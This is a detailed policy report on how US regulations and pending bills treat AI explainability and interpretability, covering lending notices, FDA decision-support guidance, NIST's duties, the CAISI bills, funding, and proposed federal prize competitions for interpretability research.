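*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Many of the data scientists interviewed for the paper relied on improvised rules of thumb to deal with such conflicts. A lender whose methods disagree could choose the one whose reasons are easiest to defend.

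### Why a notice can comply without being faithful

A notice for the second applicant could read "debts relative to income; length of credit history". This would probably meet the rule, because the model scored both factors and both affected the result. Neither factor would have added any points without the other, but the applicant would naturally conclude that each had counted against them separately. The rule allows a notice to give this wrong impression because lenders need not describe how or why a factor mattered.

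Regulation B forbids false reasons, so the lender would be breaking the law if the network relied on the applicant's postcode and the notice gave income as the reason. But the lender might not know that the reason was false. Its explanation software might fit a simple model that imitates the network's decisions. Because income and postcode tend to go together, a model based on income could reach nearly the same decisions as a network that uses postcodes. The lender would see a close match and send out the wrong reasons. The applicant sees only the notice and cannot check it. To discover the error, an outsider would need access to the network and would have to change postcode and income separately to see which one affected the decision.

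The legal test is weaker than faithfulness in that a lender can satisfy it with a list of factors that gives no information about the computation, but stricter in that a single wrong factor violates it. Research could help lenders most with avoiding wrong factors, since they already have plenty of software that produces lists.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

In medicine, Congress made explanation a way to avoid regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for health professionals if it meets four conditions:

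1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

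Software that fails any of the conditions remains a device. Its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it, but the Cures Act does not ban it or require it to provide explanations. A program that reads X-rays fails a condition unrelated to explanation, so it is a device however clearly it explains its findings. The exemption therefore gives developers of medical image recognition no reason to invest in explanations. The same is true for software that advises patients instead of professionals.

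The fourth condition does not specify whether the "basis" of a recommendation is the computation that produced it or the medical evidence that supports it. The FDA's non-binding guidance on this question, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), advised developers to describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, the "logic or methods" behind its recommendations, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical validation. It also advised that the software show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. This advice applied even to complex or proprietary software.

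In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. Software did not meet it if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a disease, or supported urgent decisions. The FDA's reason was automation bias, which it considered more likely when software offers a single answer or a decision is urgent.

Critics thought the FDA had gone beyond the law. The lawyer Brad Thompson objected that the limit on urgent decisions was not in the statute, according to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* (2022). The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes how, because of the preference for lists, developers seemed to need a list of options for every case, even where only one was clinically appropriate. Adding unsuitable options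 to a list does not explain how the software chose the suitable one.

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced that revision with another on January 29. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), differs on several points:

| Question | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| May the software recommend a single option? | No, it is then a device | Still a device in principle, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
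| May it support urgent decisions? | No, it fails conditions 3 and 4 | No, it fails condition 4 |
| How should the developer describe the method? | Summarise the "logic or methods" | Summarise the "general approach", in suitable detail, which "could include" the logic or methods |
| How much should the doctor see? | Adequate background on inputs, logic, data and validation | Adequate background on the underlying sources, with the most relevant information first and no overload |

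One of the FDA's new examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would enforce the device rules against the heart software if it instead predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Covington notes that the agency did not define when a single option is "clinically appropriate".

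Changing "logic or methods" to "general approach" loosened the explanation requirement. Both versions list "AI/ML techniques" as an example of what a summary might mention, but the 2026 version made the logic optional, for developers to include if the level of detail called for it. The FDA kept a sentence saying that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, but did not make this a condition.

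Under this reading, a neural network could qualify even if nobody understands how it works. Suppose the antibiotic program displays the patient's symptoms, the relevant guideline and the results of its clinical trials. A doctor can check that the recommended drug fits the guideline. But the network may have recommended the drug because the patient was on a ward where doctors had often prescribed it. The doctor would then have reviewed a good argument for the drug, but not the computation that selected it. The check is still useful, because patients need the right drug more than a faithful account of the software. However, the ward may stop being a good guide to the right drug, for example when another hospital buys the program. The displayed reasons would not alert the doctor to this problem, though the description of the training data might alert a careful one.

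On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. The paper sets no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but the agency intends to follow it with formal guidance. Earlier that year, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which can speed up development and review but is not approval, to two systems that draft reports on chest X-rays. Both systems analyse images, so they count as devices regardless of how well a radiologist can check their drafts.

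### Two bills on documentation

Two proposals in the 119th Congress would impose wider duties on AI companies. Both would give the main role to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. Neither had become law by early December 2026, so both will probably lapse when this Congress ends.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act is a bipartisan House bill by Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The FTC would consult NIST and other agencies and then set disclosure requirements. As FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports, developers would have to document:

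- the sources of the training data and how the company manages the data
- the model's purposes and possible unintended consequences
- the computing power used for training
- testing before the model's commercial release
- precautions for questions on risky subjects, such as health, elections, hiring and biological weapons.

Fully open-source models would be exempt, and small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period.

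Beyer promoted the bill as an answer to the "black box" problem, in which users cannot tell why a model gave a particular response. But the items on this list provide transparency, not explainability or interpretability. They could still help users, since someone who learns that a model's training data contained few medical texts has good reason to distrust its medical advice. The documents could also help researchers, who can investigate strange behaviour more easily if they know what the model learned from.

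The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced in 2025, would require large companies to assess the effects of automated systems used in important decisions, such as those on credit, housing and jobs, and to send summaries to the FTC. The assessment comes closer to explanation than anything in the foundation model bill. In the 2022 and 2023 versions, it included how explainable the system is and what consumers can learn about the factors behind a decision, including which changes would have produced a different result. Companies would still mainly have to assess and document these things, so a company could find that consumers receive poor explanations and still submit a complete report. Regulation B, by contrast, requires lenders to give each refused applicant an explanation.

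### Research or cheap compliance

Supporters of explanation duties can argue that these duties create a market for research. The 2022 circular contained the clearest version of this idea. If lenders may not use a model they cannot explain, anyone who wants to sell them a more accurate model must first make it explainable. The potential market is large because the duty applies to every lender in the country, and the work does not depend on annual appropriations. Explaining accurate models also seems to be an unsolved problem. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that AI developers struggle to make their models explainable and precise, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending.

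Sceptics can reply that companies will buy the cheapest explanation that satisfies the law. A lender can run a free attribution tool and translate the top scores into familiar phrases. It can also avoid the problem by keeping its old points system, in which case the duty produces no research and may reduce accuracy. The medical exemption seems to work similarly. The law firm Katten, writing in the National Law Review, advised developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labelling and user interfaces that support doctors' independent judgement. This sensible advice could make the software safer, but it creates work for writers and designers, not for people who study the inside of neural networks.

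The evidence for both views is indirect, since it consists of legal texts and lawyers' advice rather than measurements of research spending before and after a rule. The texts favour the sceptics in one respect, because each rule creates demand for what it requires and no current rule explicitly requires a test of faithfulness. Lenders produce lists of factors to comply with Regulation B, and medical software developers produce labels and displays to qualify for the Cures Act exemption. A mandate would probably do more for interpretability research if companies had to show that their explanations match their models, as the CFPB demanded in its 2022 footnote. But regulators could not enforce such a requirement without an accepted measure of faithfulness, which researchers still lack. No single lender has much reason to pay for a measurement method that all its competitors could use, so the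 task falls to public research funding or a standards agency such as NIST.

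## NIST and the bills to give its AI centre a duty on interpretability

Congress has ordered NIST to define explainability and interpretability but never to measure them. In June 2026 a House committee added a single clause mentioning both to H.R. 9363, a bill that would write NIST's AI testing centre into law. The clause's wording would leave NIST free to do very little about either property. The centre was renamed CAISSI in September 2026 and appears as CAISI in earlier budget documents and news reports.

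### What the 2020 Act requires

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of that year's defence authorisation act. It gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Among other things, the framework must "establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness". The Act names twelve of these aspects and lists explainability and interpretability separately.

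The word "shall" makes this a duty, but only to define terms. By contrast, NIST's director "may" support measurement research on trustworthy AI, which "may include" work in nine areas. One is auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for accuracy, transparency, verifiability and safety. The list doesn't mention explainability or interpretability, although its last item covers anything else the director considers critical. NIST can therefore fund research on measuring interpretability, but it doesn't have to.

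Two neighbouring provisions go slightly further. A 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence* section for NIST, requires the director to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, for purposes such as making AI more explainable. The U.S. Code also lists "algorithmic explainability" among the topics of the AI research programme that the 2020 Act set up at the Energy Department, whereas Congress gave NIST the work on definitions.

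### Four principles and a framework

NIST had started work on explainability before the Act. In February 2019 an executive order told the agency to plan for AI standards. The resulting plan named explainability as one of seven properties of trustworthy AI, as Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) recounts. NIST published a draft on explainability in August 2020, more than four months before the Act became law, and the final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in September 2021. Congress cannot take much credit for it. The principles are:

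1. Explanation. The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
2. Meaningful. The people who receive the explanation can understand it.
3. Explanation accuracy. The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
4. Knowledge limits. The system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

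If a lending model relied on an applicant's postcode but the notice attributes the refusal to the applicant's debts, the notice satisfies the first two principles but fails the third, which is equivalent to faithfulness. Under the fourth, a model built for salaried employees should not produce a score for a farmer with an irregular income.

NIST separated the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision because a system can reach the right answer and give a false reason for it. NIST wrote that researchers had established ways to score decisions but were still developing ways to score explanations, and its paper offers none. To provide one, NIST would have needed a quantity to report, a procedure that different laboratories could repeat, and test cases with known answers. For example, engineers might plant one fault in each of 100 copies of a model and count how many faults an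 explanation tool identified.

NIST responded to the 2020 Act with its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines both words, as Congress had ordered. Its practical advice is modest and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. Organisations can manage a lack of explainability by describing how the system works in terms that suit the user's role and knowledge. They can often address a lack of interpretability by telling users why the system made a particular recommendation.

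The framework's "measure" function, one of its four main functions, sets the goal that an organisation should explain, validate and document its model and interpret the output in context, but it gives no method for doing this. Each organisation decides how well it must explain the model and how to check the explanation. Organisations can also record that they will not or cannot measure a characteristic. This lets them be honest when researchers have no accepted measure, but it also lets a company follow the framework without ever testing an explanation.

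A bipartisan House task force on AI reached a similar view of the whole framework in 2024, writing that it sets only a "theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document", as quoted in FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. That bill, by Representative Ted Lieu, would require federal agencies to use the framework, which is currently voluntary. Agencies would then have to adopt its vocabulary, but they still couldn't use it to compare two explanation tools.

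### The Great American AI Act draft

No law establishes the centre, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that it was unhealthy for each administration to set up a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should make the centre permanent and wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

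Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in early June. Most of its nearly 270 pages concern other subjects, such as audits of AI developers, limits on state AI laws and help for workers. But the part on CAISI treats interpretability more seriously than any of the other texts described here.

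First, the bill defines "AI interpretability" as "the degree to which humans are able to accurately understand, explain, and evaluate" how a model processes information, represents concepts, weighs factors, forms intermediate plans and produces outputs. The definition also covers whether people can find the causes of harmful or deceptive behaviour. A sentence telling users why they got a recommendation would do little to meet it. Models represent concepts and form plans internally, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these processes.

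The draft also makes keeping the United States ahead in interpretability one of the centre's purposes. But the centre's duties are weaker, and only one of the 27 mentions interpretability. It would require the director to support guidelines, best practices and voluntary standards for security and reliability "in areas such as" interpretability and data centre security. Another duty is more promising, although it doesn't mention interpretability. The director would have to coordinate or develop ways of testing AI systems, which includes cataloguing the metrics that companies and universities already use and checking whether they work. If the centre applied this to explanation tools, it would do the work that the 2021 principles left undone.

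The draft would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The money would fund research and testing, but the centre would also have to use some of it to license private auditors of AI developers, review their reports and run a system for reporting incidents. It could charge fees to recover some of the cost. The section would expire after three years.

### H.R. 9363 and amendment 083

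Obernolte then introduced a much shorter bill on the centre alone, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18. Its four other sponsors included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee. On June 25, the committee replaced the bill's text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

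The new version would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would mainly evaluate AI systems for risks to national and economic security, under voluntary agreements with developers, and would have no power to make or enforce rules. The new version drops the definition of interpretability and the purpose of leading the world in it. The only remaining mention is in a requirement that the director support NIST's laboratories in developing standards for "measuring and improving the security and reliability" of AI systems, in areas such as robustness and interpretability.

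Foushee's amendment 083 added a second mention. According to the record kept by the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, the committee adopted it by voice vote. The text, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), is a phrase to be attached to the end of an existing clause. Its effect depends on the words above it, which are nested in four layers:

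1. The director "shall carry out the following" duties.
2. One duty is to support NIST's laboratories in the development and voluntary adoption of standards, guidelines and best practices on certain subjects.
3. One subject is the testing and evaluation of "covered" AI systems.
4. Amendment 083 adds: "including any such testing and evaluation to advance the explainability and interpretability" of those systems.

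The "shall" in the first layer applies to the support in the second, so a director who refused the laboratories all help with standards for testing AI would be breaking the law. Foushee's phrase is two layers further down, as an example of what the standards may cover, and the word "any" weakens it further. Work by the laboratories on tests that advance interpretability would count as part of the duty, but nothing clearly requires them to do it.

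The clause therefore gives an example of an existing duty rather than creating a new one. It does not require anyone to test a model, publish a standard or fund research, and companies could ignore any standards that resulted.

Supporters of the amendment can reasonably reply that the 2020 Act also listed explainability and interpretability after the word "including", and NIST defined both. Officials tend to work through such lists, however a court would interpret the wording. But the 2020 Act directly named the two properties as things to define, while the amendment's phrase "any such testing" is looser. To compel NIST to act, a clause would need to specify an action and preferably a deadline, for example by requiring NIST to publish within two years a test of whether explanations match what a model computed.

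The clause also adds little permission, because CAISI can already work on interpretability and has a part in the AI Forge programme without any of these bills. The amendment might protect that work, though. The bill is mostly about security, and a future director could decide that interpretability falls outside the centre's mission. If Foushee's wording were in the law, staff and members of Congress could cite it. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the centre's goals and the metrics for judging its work, which would give members an occasion to ask about explanation tests.

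*Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, describes the amendment more broadly, as one "to include explainability and interpretability research for frontier AI systems". The adopted wording is "testing and evaluation", not research. Research might produce a better way to trace a model's reasoning, while testing shows how well an existing method performs, and the bill concerns standards for that testing. It does not provide for the grants or laboratory projects that the press release alone would lead readers to expect.

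The bill does require NIST to carry out "a program of measurement research" to benchmark what AI systems can and cannot do over time. Because this provision is mandatory, amendment 083 would have had more force there. As written, the programme is meant to help officials decide which systems the bill covers, and NIST could satisfy the requirement with tests of hacking or chemistry skills.

### Gaps that the wording leaves

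The bill defines neither explainability nor interpretability. NIST's laboratories would presumably use the 2023 framework, which defines interpretability as the meaning of a system's output given the system's purpose. A standard based on that definition could concern how clearly software presents its results to users. The definition in the June draft would have directed the laboratories towards the model's internal workings, and dropping it may matter more than anything amendment 083 adds.

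"Covered" systems have no definition yet either. NIST would have 180 days after enactment to publish one, which must identify systems with implications for national or economic security, probably the most capable general models. Software that scores loan applicants or recommends antibiotics might well fall outside the definition, so the amendment could pass without improving the explanations that borrowers and doctors receive. The bill's older mention of interpretability applies more broadly, to AI systems in general.

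Access to models is another difficulty. A laboratory that wants to check an explanation by intervening on a model needs the weights, or at least a way to read and change the activations. Developers of the leading closed models would have to agree to provide this, because the bill does not let the centre require it. The centre would need a company's consent to publish what it shares, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections may persuade developers to cooperate, but if the centre learned from a developer's data that a model's explanations were false, a consumer regulator could not act on that information.

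The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service pay rules. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew the proposal, saying that the right number was not yet clear. Interpretability would compete for those posts with work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and foreign models.

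At the same meeting, the committee approved the READ AI Models Act, which concerns transparency rather than interpretability. The bill would have NIST run a pilot programme on voluntary templates for documenting AI models, according to the House Science Committee's summary.

### The money

Since 2021 Congress has authorised, appropriated and debated quite different sums for NIST's work on AI. None of those in this table is reserved for interpretability.

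| Sum | Fiscal years | Kind of money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $64 million, rising to $93.7 million a year, for NIST's AI work under the 2020 Act | 2021–2025 | Authorised | Expired |
| At least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science | 2026 | Appropriated | Enacted |
| Up to $10 million for CAISI | 2026 | Appropriated | Enacted |
| $73 million for NIST's AI work, including $27–28 million for CAISI | 2027 | Requested by the President | Congress has not finished the 2027 bills |
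| $20 million a year for the centre under H.R. 9363 | 2027–2032 | Proposed authorisation | Approved in committee only |
| $100 million a year for the centre under the June draft | 2027–2029 | Proposed authorisation | Discussion draft |

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the 2026 figures from the statement that congressional negotiators attached to the spending law. Under it, NIST's AI research gets "no less than" $55 million and CAISI gets "up to" $10 million, so NIST could give the centre less than $10 million and still comply. Congress provided this money after the 2020 Act's authorisation had run out, which is lawful and common.

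NIST's spending plan for fiscal year 2026 was still under review in the executive branch in June 2026, more than eight months into the year, according to a timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The budget does not make clear how much of the $55 million went to work on explanations.

The President requested $73 million for NIST's AI work in 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), from the House Science Committee, puts the 2026 level at $56 million. Nearly all of the extra $17 million would go to NIST's AI centre, CAISI, along with most or all of the 34 new posts. NIST's slides show the centre's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million, while the committee puts the new budget at $27 million, apparently because it left out about $0.9 million in routine adjustments. The planned work is testing commercial models, analysing Chinese ones, studying cyber, chemical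 and biological threats and tracking the progress of AI, and neither document mentions interpretability.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, double what Congress appropriated for 2026 but well below the President's request for 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in his June draft, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Babin also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported. A low authorisation would not stop Congress from appropriating more, though members who want to hold spending down could cite it.

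The proposed cuts to NIST's laboratories are a bigger problem, because H.R. 9363 relies on the laboratories to write the standards, with the centre in a supporting role. NIST's laboratory programmes received $843.9 million for 2026. The President asked for $729.2 million for 2027, and the House version of the spending bill had $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Either figure would be a cut of about 14%. The administration plans to protect AI work, so the scientists who would develop explanation tests might keep their funding. But a measurement standard also needs statisticians, psychologists and people who run comparisons between laboratories, and some of them may work in unprotected programmes.

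### December 2026 and the new majority

None of these bills had become law by early December. The furthest step on record is the committee's approval of H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. The June draft was never meant to pass in its original form. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned its part on audits and transparency reports for the largest developers into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would also write CAISI into law, MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reported in February.

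All of these bills will lapse on January 3 unless Congress includes their text in a law that passes before then. The 2020 Act passed this way, as part of a defence bill in the last days of a Congress, and H.R. 9363 could plausibly do the same. A unanimous committee vote and White House support for making the centre permanent improve its chances.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. The change may matter less for federal support of interpretability research than for AI regulation, because members of both parties sponsored H.R. 9363 and the Republican who wrote it wanted five times as much money for the centre. Foushee will be in the majority and could ask for stronger wording than she got in June. Senator Maria Cantwell, who leads the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee and sponsors the Senate bill, will be better placed to advance it. Democrats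 may also want additions that Republicans would resist. Foushee offered and withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments in June, and with enough such additions a bill could lose its Republican votes or the President's signature.

The new majority's first major decision will probably be about funding. If Congress extends the current stopgap funding into the spring, the new members will settle the 2027 budget, including the cut to NIST's laboratories and the increase for CAISI. They could also use the statement that accompanies the spending law to direct NIST to spend part of its AI money on testing explanations. That would be quicker than passing H.R. 9363, and it might do more for interpretability than amendment 083 because it would come with funds.

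## Prize competitions and grand challenges for interpretability

Three sets of bills in the 119th Congress would offer federal prizes for AI research and name interpretability as a possible or required subject. None had become law by early December 2026, and all will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Even if passed, none would provide money without a separate appropriation. The competitions would also need judges who can tell a good explanation of a model from a bad one, a measurement problem that NIST has left open since 2021.

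### When a prize works

An agency pays prize money only for results, so officials don't have to guess which team or method will succeed. DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles worked this way. In 2004 the best vehicle covered about seven miles, and DARPA kept its $1 million. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team won $2 million. The result was hard to dispute because the judges only had to check the route and the time.

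Prizes therefore suit problems where the agency can state the goal in advance and verify that someone has reached it. "Understand how a language model works" meets neither condition, because researchers could always understand more, and two teams could submit different but equally plausible accounts of the same behaviour. A panel would have to pick the one it found more convincing, much as a grant panel does, except that the teams would already have paid for the work.

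That cost affects who enters. A team has a financial reason to compete if

chance of winning × prize + other benefits > cost of the work

Suppose the prize is $1 million and each project costs $300,000. With three equally good teams, each wins about $333,000 on average, so entering is just worthwhile. With ten, the average falls to $100,000, and entering makes sense only if the resulting publicity, papers or products are worth at least another $200,000. A company that already studies its own models gets those benefits and can absorb a loss, but a university laboratory often can't, especially if the work needs expensive computing. The public prize money may then go to a company for research it would have done anyway.

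### The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act

Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3336 on December 3, 2025. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to hold at least one competition on interpretability and at least one on adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to resist attacks meant to make it produce wrong or harmful outputs. *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, the announcement from Hassan's office, presents both subjects as a defence against foreign adversaries, which may be why the sponsors chose DHS over NSF.

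The U.S. Senate bill defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can "accurately understand" how a model makes decisions and considers inputs, and how its outputs or behaviour respond when the inputs change. The word "accurately" excludes explanations that are satisfying but false. The definition covers mechanistic interpretability but doesn't favour it, because researchers can study how outputs respond to inputs without examining the model's internals, as many attribution methods do.

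DHS would have 270 days after enactment to start the interpretability competition. The research would have to be relevant to AI products that are widely used or on the market. DHS would consult NIST, NSF, the Commerce Department, the National Cyber Director and industry experts, and it could pay an outside organisation to design and run the competition.

The bill would also let DHS divide the competition into phases, open to the same contestants or to different ones. It suggests three kinds of entry: frameworks for interpretability, interpretable models and "unique basic research". Phases could help small teams if DHS paid for promising proposals first and for results later. They would also spare judges from ranking a working model against a theory.

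DHS would write the judging criteria, but it would have to consider three things:

- how far an entry advances "broadly applicable principles" of interpretability
- its practical value in making AI more understandable and reliable in "high-risk, high-value use cases"
- how likely the research is to create standards for interpretability in government or industry.

None of these requires judges to check whether an explanation is faithful, although the definition implies that it should be. They also depend heavily on predictions. It may not be clear until years after DHS has paid the winner whether a principle applies broadly or an industry will adopt a standard. The robustness competition would be easier to judge because the bill suggests a red-teaming phase, in which testers attack the submitted models and record which attacks succeed. The bill suggests no comparable test for interpretability,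 but DHS could add one.

DHS would have to report to the House and Senate homeland security committees within 180 days after "the first prize competition concludes". The report would cover what the results contributed to both fields, what gaps remain and what Congress should do next. If the robustness competition finished first, the report could be due before the interpretability competition had produced results, and the bill doesn't require a second report.

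S. 3336 would authorise $10 million in total for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year for two subjects. An even split would give interpretability $1 million a year, which might also have to cover the cost of running the contest. The whole field would then get about as much each year as DARPA had planned to spend on a single team in its Explainable AI programme.

The funding clause also has a drafting problem. It authorises $10 million "to carry out this section", but the section contains only that sentence, so read literally the money has no purpose. The competitions are in sections 3 and 4, and the report is in section 5. The drafters presumably meant "this Act", and a committee could fix the mistake by changing one word. Even uncorrected, it might do little harm, because Congress can appropriate money without a specific authorisation. Any funding would depend on later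 spending laws, although Hassan's announcement describes the bill as "investing $10 million".

Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, announced a House companion on September 30, 2026. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports it. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that the bill would invest in new talent and broaden interpretability research. A prize can attract newcomers, but only those who can afford to work before they are paid, so Carson's argument is stronger if DHS uses the optional phases to pay teams early. The Senate bill was still in committee around the time of Pfluger's announcement, with no recorded activity since its introduction.

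Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had proposed paying for the research directly. His amendment to the 2026 defence authorisation bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 2900* (2025), would have given DARPA 90 days to identify research on "methods to analyze model internals" and on detecting hidden behaviours, and to start work on mechanistic interpretability. DARPA would have shared the findings with other scientists, except where secrecy or national security prevented it, and reported to Congress within a year. The amendment did not specify an amount of funding. Direct funding suits open-ended research better than a prize, because DARPA could have paid several teams to explore the problem without first defining what would count as winning.

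### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The Future of AI Innovation Act would create "grand challenges", prize competitions on problems the government considers important. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced it in 2024 as S. 4178 and reintroduced it in February 2026 as S. 3952. The original text, published in April 2024, did not mention explainability or interpretability. Its closest item was "safety and controls" for AI applications.

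The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill and reported it in December 2024. That version, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), listed this among the possible priorities: "To promote explainability and mechanistic interpretability of artificial intelligence systems." The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) repeats that priority verbatim and adds another, "fundamental understanding" of AI, whose four example domains are interpretability, control, steerability and robustness against foreign adversaries.

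| | S. 4178 as introduced, April 2024 | S. 4178 as reported, December 2024 | S. 3952, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities on the list | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Explainability and mechanistic interpretability | Not named | Named | Named |
| Separate priority on fundamental understanding | No | No | Yes, including interpretability |
| Must agencies hold prizes or make similar investments? | Yes, if Congress provides money | No | No |
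| Must officials publish measures of success? | No | Yes | Yes |

The committee's rewrite added interpretability but made the prize programme optional. Under the original text, agencies "shall" hold prize competitions or make other research investments, and the President would have to ensure that they announced at least three within a year of the list's completion. Under the rewrite, officials "may" establish the prize programme, and the list of priorities "may include" interpretability. The White House could therefore run no prizes, or run several and ignore interpretability. Both rewritten texts still call the programme "required" a few lines later, which looks like a leftover from earlier drafting. In 2026 the list grew to 14 priorities, including maritime navigation, fentanyl detection and outdated government software, which gave the White House more alternatives to interpretability.

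The bill is stricter about measurement. It would require the White House science office to publish a specific problem statement and "clear targets, success metrics, and validation protocols" for each priority and challenge that officials select. This would rule out a prize simply for the best work on interpretability, and could usefully force officials to choose a narrower goal, such as finding a known fault in a model. The requirement fits less well with the new priority on fundamental understanding, which calls for "new and transformative paradigms", because officials can't write a validation protocol for a paradigm that doesn't exist yet.

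The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends interpretability prizes, along with grants, tax credits and promises to buy the resulting tools. It also suggests that NIST could start developing standard metrics and benchmarks for interpretability, but says this may be premature given the state of the research. If so, prizes that depend on such metrics may also be premature, unless the organisers build their own test.

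The 2026 bill also provides for a study that could show whether prizes are worth using. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would examine existing federal competitions and ask whether the winning technology would have appeared without the prize, whether the prize made it appear sooner, and whether a grant or contract would have produced something similar. A later study would apply the same questions to the new AI prizes. The questions would be hard to answer because auditors can't observe what would have happened without the prize, but they could ask the losing teams what they would have done otherwise.

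Only companies based in the United States and American citizens or permanent residents could win. A foreign doctoral student at an American university could do the research but not win as an individual. The prize section would expire after five years and sets no spending limit. Agencies could hold their own competitions only if Congress appropriated money for them.

In 2024 the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. A few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected, and it was left out, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, which received the new version in February 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the new version, has also included a section on federal grand challenges in a much larger AI bill, whose text her office has published.

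### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The AI Grand Challenges Act would create a firmer duty, but it would apply to AI research in general. Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced it on February 9, 2026, as S. 3809 and H.R. 7434. An earlier version made no progress in 2024. PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists the House bill as in committee.

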